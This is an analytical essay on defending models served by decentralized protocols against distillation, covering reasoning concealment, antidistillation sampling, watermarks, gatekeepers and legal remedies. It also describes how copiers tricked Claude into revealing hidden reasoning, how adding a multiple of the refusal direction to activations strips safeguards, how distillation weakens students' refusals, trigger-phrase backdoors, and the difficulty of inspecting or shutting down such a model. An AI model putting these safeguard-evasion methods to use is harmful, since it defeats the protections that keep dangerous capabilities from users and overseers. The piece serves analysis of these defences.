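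Open code makes evasion easier too. Copiers already use quality checks to detect countermeasures, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory. If the classifier were published, a copier could test prompts on their own computer until one passed, without alerting anybody. The protocol could split the classifier into stages, like the main model, so that nobody holds all of it, but copiers could still learn by seeing which of their queries it refused.

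Refusing suspicious queries has a further limit, because copiers can move to whichever model has the weakest protection. Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity work from Anthropic's Fable model but gave up when Fable's safeguards made the results worse. It switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff thought those were less protected. The owner of a well-defended model might be satisfied with that outcome, but a protocol with weak defences would become the copiers' next target.

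### Hiding the reasoning

Student models usually learn much more from written-out reasoning than from answers alone, so hiding the reasoning is one of the more promising defences. It helps less on tasks where a copier can learn from the model's actions. According to Interconnects, Google probably began hiding the reasoning of its Gemini models because it feared distillation.

Anthropic's models return their reasoning encrypted, in what the company calls thinking blocks. A developer's program sends the blocks back with each new message so the model can use its earlier reasoning. Anthropic also has Claude summarize its reasoning, which makes stolen records less useful for training a student model.

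Copiers found ways to make Claude reveal the reasoning anyway. One company ran over twelve thousand test requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign. *Preserved thinking* describes the rule Anthropic introduced in response. The service now checks that a thinking block comes back with exactly the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If they differ, the service returns an error or, if the developer chooses, removes the block and lets the model continue without it. On the newest models the rule covers every account. On several slightly older ones it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. On some models, a block also works only for the account that created it or a linked account, so copiers can't simply move their records to a new account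 after a ban.

The rule also affects honest developers. Many programs shorten old messages during a long task or change the available tools partway through, and both now cause errors unless developers rewrite their software. Removing the blocks avoids the errors but can make the model write many more tokens, which customers pay for. Anthropic gives no figures for how much reasoning the rule has kept from copiers.

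A protocol could give its customers only summaries of the model's reasoning, but participants in the first stage would still see the full reasoning without having to trick the model into revealing it. The other machines needed to write the summaries would see it too.

If every machine that needs old reasoning has a copy of the encryption key, one dishonest participant can publish it. The protocol could instead split the key so that, for example, 7 of 10 participants must cooperate to decrypt a block. That would stop a customer from reading stored blocks, but the first stage would still need the decrypted text to continue the conversation. Keeping the reasoning from the participants would require trusted hardware in every first-stage machine.

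### Altering the outputs

A service can answer queries in a way that makes poor training data, instead of refusing them. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends subtly altering the responses sent to suspected copiers.

One method from 2025, antidistillation sampling, changes how the software picks each token. Normally it picks token k in proportion to exp(z(k)/T), where z(k) is the token's logit and T the temperature. Under this method it uses

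exp(z(k)/T + λ·Δ(k)).

Δ(k) estimates how much training on token k would harm a student, and λ sets the strength of the alteration. Suppose the model would write "so" with probability 70% and "hence" with probability 30%. If Δ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "hence", and λ is 2, the probabilities become 24% and 76%. Either word leaves the sentence correct, but the software is now more likely to choose the one estimated to harm the student more.

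The protocol can't know which student the copier will train, so it estimates Δ from a small stand-in model. Let θ be that model's weights and g the gradient of its loss on some test. Moving the weights slightly in the direction of g makes the model worse at the test. Then

Δ(k) ≈ [ln p(k; θ + εg) − ln p(k; θ)] / ε,

where ε is a small number and p is the stand-in model's probability for the token. A token with a high Δ is one that a slightly worse model would be more likely to write. The calculation runs the stand-in model twice for each token, which adds some cost to every answer.

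In published tests on mathematics, students trained on this altered text learned much less than students trained on ordinary text from a teacher of similar accuracy. Stronger alteration also made the teacher less accurate. Trace rewriting, proposed in 2026, uses another model to rewrite the teacher's finished reasoning so that it stays coherent and reaches the same answer but makes worse training material. The teacher therefore doesn't have to choose unnatural tokens as it reasons. The reported effect is strong, with no loss in the teacher's accuracy.

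Both kinds of alteration leave the answer correct, because customers are paying for correct answers, and copiers can exploit this weakness. They can discard the reasoning, have an open model write new reasoning for each problem, and keep whatever reaches the teacher's answer. They can also train small students on samples from several services and avoid any service whose samples give bad results. A defence tested against one student and one way of training may therefore fail against a copier who knows about it.

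Honest customers may also object, especially if they aren't told. In June 2026 Anthropic apologized for releasing Fable 5 with safeguards that users couldn't see (statement reproduced in Willison 2026). It had chosen invisible safeguards because it could release them quickly and aim them narrowly, a choice it called "the wrong tradeoff".

If the protocol's code were open, customers would know about the alteration, which resolves the complaint about secrecy, but copiers would also know exactly what to undo. The protocol could keep g secret, but every machine that picks tokens needs it. If the protocol also returned altered logits, a copier who had obtained g and the stand-in model could calculate Δ(k) for each token and subtract it. If it returned only text, the copier could still identify the altered passages and leave them out.

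The last stage calculates the logits before they are altered, so its owners could train on the originals. They could also skip the alteration, perhaps for a fee. Other replicas could repeat the calculation to catch them, but checking is harder when the software deliberately gives some customers different answers. Altering every customer's answers would make checking simpler but reduce quality for honest customers, while altering only suspects' answers would again require identifying the suspects.

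### Watermarks that survive into a student

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that a reader wouldn't notice. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves at each position, then slightly raises the logits of the green tokens. Researchers have found that a student model trained on enough watermarked text picks up some of the preference for green tokens.

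Anyone with the key can then test the student. Suppose the tester collects 10,000 tokens from a suspected student and 5,200 are green. Ordinary text should be about half green, or 5,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. The result is 4 standard deviations above the average, and a count at least that high would happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000. A weaker preference needs more text, since the number of standard deviations grows with the square root of the number of tokens.

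A mild watermark hardly changes the answers, so honest customers lose little. It can provide evidence of copying afterwards, but only if the tester can get enough text from the student, and it doesn't prevent the copying. A copier can also weaken the watermark by having another model paraphrase the answers before training, or by mixing them with text from elsewhere.

In a protocol, the participants who run the last stage would have to apply the watermark, so they would hold the key. A participant who copied the model could use the logits from before watermarking and leave no trace. If the key leaked, copiers could find and rewrite training text with too many green tokens, and anyone could forge the watermark in somebody else's text. The biggest difficulty comes after detection. If the test showed that a popular open model had learned from the protocol's outputs, it wouldn't show which pseudonymous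 customer bought the answers, and the model's maker might have bought them from someone else. Participants could warn the public, but a protocol has no legal department to act on the evidence.

### Contract terms and the law

Companies can forbid competitors from training on their outputs, and the terms for Claude and GPT generally do. According to Interconnects, companies had largely not enforced this rule, and before the recent Chinese cases there was only one prominent case of restricted corporate accounts. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits when it published its first disclosure, and no court appears to have ruled on this kind of claim since.

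The Straits Times states that distillation isn't illegal. *License to Distill*, by the investment firm Variant, suggests that a legal claim would depend partly on how the copier got access. It contrasts good-faith use of a valid account with use by someone the company has banned. It classifies a service that resells paid access and saves the conversations as authorized, along with a user who sells their own records. Fake accounts and continued use after a ban give a company a much stronger complaint than training alone would.

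A permissionless protocol would probably treat every holder of a valid credential as authorized. Its participants could publish terms that forbid distillation, but it's unclear who would be the other party to a customer's contract. They might set up a foundation to hold the rights and sue. The foundation would need to identify customers who paid under pseudonyms, find them in a country whose courts would help, and prove what they did with the answers. Relying on lawsuits would also be a change of approach, since Long wrote that ownership of a protocol's model "does not rely on contracts or external enforcement."

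Governments have offered the companies some support, but less than their public statements suggest. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft, and raised the possibility of using the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. By mid-October the government had not put any company on that list over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. A month later, Congress still had not passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power abroad, including what they would need to train student models, but it doesn't regulate distillation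 itself.

A protocol couldn't count on this kind of help. The American measures are meant to protect American companies, while a protocol's participants may be spread across dozens of countries and include some of the firms the measures target. Sanctions could even harm the protocol, because participants in the United States might break the law by serving a blacklisted customer they had no way to identify.

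### Price and single-use credentials

The single-use credentials that Long proposed have one advantage over the companies' arrangements, because the trainers receive the full price for each query. According to the American agencies, Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Anthropic also describes fraudulent accounts opened with stolen cards. If a protocol accepts only credentials paid for in advance, copiers can't share a flat-rate subscription or pay with somebody else's card.

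For the largest campaigns, the full price could be substantial. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the range Interconnects assumed for the earlier campaigns, the total would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or $15 million to $38 million at $10 per million tokens. Adding the earlier example's $5 million for training a student would give an excludability ratio of 0.20 to 0.43 for a $100 million model, well above the 0.1 threshold Long and colleagues suggest. But Alibaba used some of those exchanges for other work, and a copier who chose prompts carefully could need far fewer.

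Raising the price for everyone is a poor defence, because it hurts honest customers more than copiers. In the earlier example, the copier's 32 billion tokens cost $320,000 out of a total bill of more than $5 million. A company could charge heavy users a higher rate, but in a protocol they could avoid it by splitting their purchases among many keys.

Credentials also don't record why someone is asking a question, and their holders can resell them. A protocol that sells 100 trillion tokens a year sells those 32 billion in less than three hours, so a copier who spread the purchases over a few weeks would barely affect the market price.

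Individual participants might not want to turn copiers away. Suppose one of them holds 0.1% of the credentials and sells a copier the full $320,000 worth of outputs. If a third of the price is left after the cost of running the model, the seller keeps about $107,000. If the copy later costs the trainers $30 million in lost sales, the seller's share of the loss is $30,000. The seller gains about $77,000 overall, while the participants as a group lose nearly $30 million. A rule against resale would help only if the protocol could recognize the final user, and it would remove the open market through which Long wanted trainers to get paid.

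### Voting in rules or using a gatekeeper

Defenders of protocols can reply that the participants could vote to change the software, and Long expected such protocols to have their own governance. A vote could add limits, a watermark or a required classifier, and machines running a different version would be excluded from the network.

Votes work best for rules that seldom change, but copiers change tactics quickly. MiniMax, for example, switched to a new Anthropic model within a day. If a vote took a week, copiers would have a week to use each new trick, and they would learn what was coming from the public debate. Participants could elect a small committee with emergency powers, but it would do much of what a company's security team does.

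A more practical option is a gatekeeper. The participants would appoint an organization to serve customers and program their machines to reject any query without its signature. It would work roughly like this:

1. The customer proves their identity to the gatekeeper and buys credentials.
2. The gatekeeper checks the query against its limits and classifiers, signs it and sends it to the first stage.
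3. The model's answer returns to the gatekeeper, which removes the reasoning and adds a watermark.
4. The customer receives the edited answer under terms that the gatekeeper can enforce in court.

A gatekeeper that edits the model's outputs could work about as well against ordinary customers as a company's defences do, slowing copiers without stopping them. It could also keep its classifiers secret even if the rest of the protocol's code were public. It wouldn't protect against participants, since the tokens and logits pass through their machines before it edits them.

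The gatekeeper would never hold the weights, so the model would remain unextractable under the UPM definition. But the gatekeeper could read customers' conversations, refuse to serve whole countries, raise its fee or shut down under government pressure. Access would depend on one organization's permission, which is what Long wanted protocols to avoid. Customers would be in much the same position as a private company's customers, except that the participants could vote to replace the gatekeeper.

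Several competing gatekeepers would reduce that dependence but weaken the defence. If each earns a fee per query, the one with the loosest checks gets the most business, including from copiers. To encourage care, the participants could give each gatekeeper its own watermark key and require a deposit, which it would lose if its watermark turned up in a copied model. But a dishonest gatekeeper could then put an honest one's deposit at risk by buying its answers, training a small model on them and publishing that model. Somebody would have to judge whether the honest gatekeeper had been careless, so the protocol would need a trusted judge in addition to trusted gatekeepers.

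## What withholding the weights still protects

Even if a protocol can't stop customers from training good student models on its model's answers, the participants still hold the original weights. The value of those weights depends on what people can do with the original model that they can't do with a student, and on whether customers keep paying for the original once a student exists.

### What people can do with the weights

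The table compares someone who has the model's complete, working weights with a customer, who buys answers, and a distiller, who has trained a student model on those answers.

| | Holder of the original weights | Customer | Distiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model without paying | yes | no | only the student |
| Fine-tune it | yes | only if the participants sell this as a service | only the student |
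| Continue its training | yes | no | only the student |
| Remove its safeguards | yes | no, but can look for prompts that get around them | only the student's, if it has any |
| Inspect its internals | yes | no | only the student's, which may work differently |
| Compress it | yes | no | only the student, which may already be smaller |
| Use abilities that nobody has queried | yes, including suppressed ones | yes, if a prompt brings them out | only those the student has learned elsewhere or worked out for itself |

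Distillers have their students' weights and can change them freely, so the protocol restricts changes only to the original model. This restriction matters most when the student performs much worse than the original. Suppose a hospital group tests both models on its own records, where the original scores 70 and the student 60, and fine-tuning would add 15 points to either. Someone with the original weights could reach 85, while the distiller could reach only 75. If the student also started at 70, the hospital group would have no reason to want the original.

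A holder of the original weights can also continue training from where the protocol stopped, while a distiller has to continue from the student. Only someone with the weights can compress the original model, for example by storing 70 billion weights at half a byte each instead of two, which shrinks it from 140 gigabytes to 35. Here the protocol gives less of an advantage, because a distiller who wants a small model can train a small student.

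A protocol could let customers modify the original model without giving them the weights. Long notes that Petals introduced adapters, small additions that change a model's behaviour while leaving its weights unchanged. A common kind adds the product of two thin tables to each of the model's large tables. For a 2,048 by 2,048 table, the thin tables might hold 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, under 1% of the large table's 4.2 million. In a UPM, the participants would have to convert the adapters at every transform. They would also have to decide which adapters to accept, because a customer could train one that removes the model's refusals.

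### Does it prevent malicious fine-tuning?

Long argues that withholding the weights improves safety because nobody could remove the model's safeguards without the other participants' agreement, "effectively reducing the risk of widespread malicious fine-tuning."

Stripping safeguards is easy for someone who can run the whole model. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes research showing that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds to one direction in its activations. Whoever runs the model can replace the activations h at some layer with

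h + α·v,

where v is the refusal direction and α a number they choose. If h = (2, 5) and v = (0, 1), then α = −5 gives (2, 0), which has nothing left in the refusal direction. This takes no training at all. A customer can't reach the activations. A participant in a middle stage could try it on their own queries, but Long and colleagues assume that the protocol verifies every participant's activations, which should expose the change.

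Long's argument doesn't cover students. A student that learns the teacher's skills but not its refusals is equivalent to a model whose safeguards have been removed. Anthropic considers illicitly distilled models unlikely to retain the original's safeguards, and its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) adds that developers have released such models without safeguards that match their abilities. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has an interest in making this claim, but safeguards could be lost this way because a copier who collects programs and worked proofs receives hardly any refusals to train on. Whether a student learns to refuse depends on the data. The 2023 students of ChatGPT picked up its way of declining requests because the conversations they were trained on contained it.

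Refusals that a student already had can weaken too. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, took three small open models that had been through safety training and distilled a larger relative into each, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. They did this once in the chat format, with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and once in plain text. They also fine-tuned the same models on the same data with no teacher. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, on the test where chat-format distillation did the most damage to each student:

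| Student | Test | Before | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain text | No teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% |

Other tests changed much less, and on one of them, AdvBench, no distilled student complied with more than 6% of requests. Gemma's and Qwen's refusals weakened about as much without a teacher as with one, so further training of any kind probably causes much of the damage. A copier can therefore weaken a student's refusals without meaning to, though they could train them back in afterwards if they cared to.

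Learning from a safe teacher doesn't reliably make a student model safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make students more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, complied with only 3.1% of the jailbreaks, but the students became less safe than they were before distillation. The paper suggests that they may have magnified the teacher's small flaws or forgotten some of their earlier safety training.

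A defender of protocols can reply that a model without refusals is only as dangerous as its abilities, and that a student may lack the most dangerous ones. The best evidence for this comes from research on removing abilities from models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then used standard methods to suppress its Korean. A little fine-tuning on Korean text quickly restored the ability, so it must still have been in the weights. They then trained a new model from random weights to match the suppressed model's probabilities. The new model learned English but took much longer than the suppressed model to learn Korean, and in some runs it was nearly as slow as a model that had never seen the language. They found the same pattern when they suppressed a model's multiplication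 and division but kept its addition and subtraction.

So a thief with the weights could recover abilities the developers had suppressed, while a distiller who started from scratch mostly couldn't. But few copiers start from scratch. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues took the original model, which knew Korean, and trained it to match a model that had never seen any. The outputs became almost identical, yet the trained model still relearned Korean quickly. A copier who starts with an open model that already contains dangerous knowledge would therefore keep that knowledge, even if the teacher refuses to reveal it. These experiments also used very small models, and nobody seems to have repeated them on a leading one.

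The reply also doesn't cover dangerous skills that the teacher will demonstrate when asked. Zhipu's alleged collection of cybersecurity work is one example. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Zhipu was developing its GLM-5.3 model at the time. According to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries more about this than about lost sales because the copy can inherit dangerous abilities without the restrictions.

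Long's claim seems right about the original model and about abilities that its answers never reveal. Publishing the weights would indeed be worse, since anyone could then have all of the model's abilities at once. But a protocol that serves every paying customer gives away dangerous skills one answer at a time, and a company that screens its customers probably gives away fewer.

### Nobody can inspect the model or switch it off

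Withholding the weights also hinders people who want to check the model. Long and colleagues acknowledge in the UPM paper that the design prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety evaluations, such as looking for unwanted correlations in the activations. They warn that the design could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown or a forensic investigation.

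Outside evaluators could still send prompts, but they would probably miss some faults. If someone has trained the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase, evaluators who don't know the phrase are unlikely to find it. Long sees public data and code as the safeguard against this, but they only help if someone can check hundreds of billions of tokens and every participant computes what the code specifies. Long points out that malicious participants may try to alter a model's behaviour by sending incorrect gradients, and these would leave no trace in the published data.

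The participants could perhaps inspect the model together. One common tool is a probe, a list of numbers w that turns activations X into a score X·w, for example for how likely the model is to be lying. After a transform T the activations become X·T, and

(X·T)·(T⁻¹·w) = X·w.

The machines at a boundary could therefore convert the probe whenever they convert the weights, and its scores would stay the same. They would have to keep the converted versions secret, because anyone with 2,048 independent probes, each in its versions from the same two times, could calculate the bridge between those times. Nobody appears to have tested this method. It would also rely on participants to look for faults in a model they earn money from.

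Long calls the difficulty of stopping a protocol's model the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the core risk of protocols. A company can shut down its servers, but a protocol's model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it, and the more it earns, the less willing participants are to leave. Opponents could join during training and ruin the run with bad gradients, but a protocol that verified all work perfectly would block them.

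A UPM might be easier to stop than this suggests. If 10 machines hold the only copies of a stage and all of them delete it at once, the other stages are useless until somebody retrains the missing one. Copies saved by former participants wouldn't fit the other stages without the bridges. The participants could keep backups. A group able to delete a stage could also demand money not to.

Inspecting the original or switching it off does not affect a student. Once somebody has published a student's weights, the student keeps running on other people's computers after the protocol has shut down.

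### The parity argument

Companies that sell closed models are in a similar position to a protocol. They keep their weights private and sell answers, and they earn large revenues even though competitors distill from those answers. On this argument, a protocol only needs to keep its weights private, as these companies do, and doesn't need to prevent distillation.

Anthropic has earned a lot while copiers were collecting Claude's answers on a large scale. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* gives figures from the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and the operating loss was $693 million. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September. Amodei says distillation in itself is not a serious commercial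 threat to Anthropic, but his remarks appeared in the press days before the prospectus, when he had reason to reassure investors.

Customers seem to pay mainly for the newest models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue last quarter. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, cheap open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, but nearly two-thirds of the spending still went to Anthropic, which keeps releasing better models. A protocol that trained one model and sold access to it for years would be in a much weaker position. To avoid this, it would have to assemble the participants and computers for a new training run every several months.

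Even the companies may not keep this protection for long. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July and that Anthropic cut Claude Opus prices by 20% in September. Anthropic warns investors that advanced models may become harder to tell apart. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company also claims it will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve themselves.

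A protocol also differs from a company in ways that weaken the comparison, starting with enforcement. Anthropic said in October that new defences had cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times adds that, by Anthropic's account, the system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use. These are the company's own early figures, but a protocol without an owner is unlikely to match them. Copiers may already be moving to weaker targets. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's defences pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI. No public technical evidence supports this so far. Copiers also want strong models, so they might ignore a protocol whose model is mediocre.

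Speed is a bigger difficulty. Each new token has to pass through every stage before the model can start on the next one. With 20 stages and 50 milliseconds between machines, each token takes a second. Long and colleagues cite 6 tokens per second for a model with 70 billion weights running on Petals. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes almost three minutes, and a programming task that requires 50,000 tokens takes more than two hours. A protocol can serve many customers at once, so its total capacity may be ample even though each customer has to wait. It could shorten the wait by using fewer stages or grouping machines that are close together, though fewer stages would make it easier to collect them all.

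A student running in one datacentre has no such delay. Someone who distills a company's model has to compete with a service that is at least as fast and usually has a better model, but someone who distills a protocol's model can offer a faster and cheaper service than the protocol does. Customers may therefore prefer the student even if it is somewhat worse. This seems to be the strongest objection to the parity argument.

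Brand matters too. Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and many customers still choose Anthropic. Some want the better model, while others probably want a supplier that signs contracts, provides support and takes responsibility for their data. A protocol offers none of these services unless its participants set up an organization to provide them. A protocol does have an advantage with customers the companies turn away. Anthropic, for example, refuses firms under Chinese control, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. Those firms could buy from a protocol, but they could also use a free student model.

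The companies' revenues therefore show that a business can survive distillation if it stays ahead, serves customers quickly and earns their trust. Private weights help a company stay ahead, since competitors can't start from its latest model, but they do little for speed or trust.

### Four cases

The following cases use the earlier example, a protocol that spent $100 million on training and sells 100 trillion tokens a year at $3 per million, $1 of which repays the trainers. A company running a student in one datacentre charges $1.50 per million. The figures are invented.

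A near-perfect student scores 78 on a broad set of tasks where the original scores 79. Most customers move to the student as soon as it appears, so the trainers keep little beyond what they earned before then. A few customers who have already tested the original may stay. Control over changes to the original loses most of its value, because anyone with the student can fine-tune from almost the same starting point. If the original has dangerous abilities that it never showed, withholding the weights still keeps those from spreading, but that doesn't pay the trainers. If the copier publishes the student, everyone else gains a good free model. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls such models a public good as long as they don't have dangerous capabilities. But the trainers would have paid for it and might not do so again.

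**A student one year behind.** If the best student always matches the protocol's model from a year earlier, customers pay for one year of progress. Suppose last year's model completes 60 out of 100 programming tasks, this year's completes 75, and each completed task is worth $2 to the customer. The new model is then worth $30 more per 100 tasks, or $3 more per million tokens at 100,000 tokens per task. The protocol could charge up to $4.50 per million tokens. After $2 for serving, the trainers would get $2.50 per million, or $250 million a year, which would pay for a new $100 million model every year.

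The result depends heavily on how fast models improve. If this year's model completes only 63 tasks, it is worth $0.60 more per million tokens, so the protocol can't charge more than $2.10. The trainers get $10 million a year and can't afford the next model. In this case, withholding the weights protects the protocol's income only if the participants keep training.

A student that copies only the most profitable task could still take much of the trainers' revenue. Suppose programming accounts for $60 million of the $100 million that the trainers earn each year. A student that matches the original only at programming could take all $60 million. The trainers would then need two and a half years to recover the cost of training instead of one. Copiers seem to choose their targets this way, since Anthropic says the February campaigns targeted the abilities that most set Claude apart.

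The protocol would keep the customers who need a broad range of skills. It might also keep more of the programming customers than the example assumes, because the student models that Luo and colleagues trained closed only 19% of the gap with their teacher on long coding tasks. Those students were small, though, and a copier with more money could use a larger one. The protocol could cut its price for programming, but the narrow student is probably cheaper to run than a large general model split across the internet.

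The participants can appoint a gatekeeper who lets only approved organizations query the model. Anthropic has done something similar with its own models. It delayed wide access to Mythos for four months while it built safeguards against misuse, and it checks users who want fuller access for work in biology and cybersecurity. A review can take days or weeks, Anthropic admits in a report quoted in Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*.

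This is the case in which withholding the weights protects the most. If strangers can't buy answers, stealing the weights becomes the obvious way to copy the model, and the UPM is designed to stop that. The income might also be sufficient. Fifty organizations would have to pay $2 million each, after serving costs, to recover $100 million in a year. More than 1,900 of Anthropic's customers brought in at least $1 million each in a year, so such buyers exist, at least for the best models.

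One dishonest user could still copy the model. An organization that buys 10 million tokens a day collects 3.65 billion in a year, close to the roughly 4 billion that DeepSeek used to train its student models on R1's outputs. Whoever controls access would have to choose users with a lot to lose if caught, and monitor what they do with the answers.

The participants would need vetting too, because those in the first stage can read every prompt and answer. Vetting would turn the open protocol into a consortium of known organizations, in which nobody can rejoin under a false name, so the attack that the UPM was built to prevent would be much harder to carry out. The transforms could still stop a member from assembling a complete model by moving between stages over the years.
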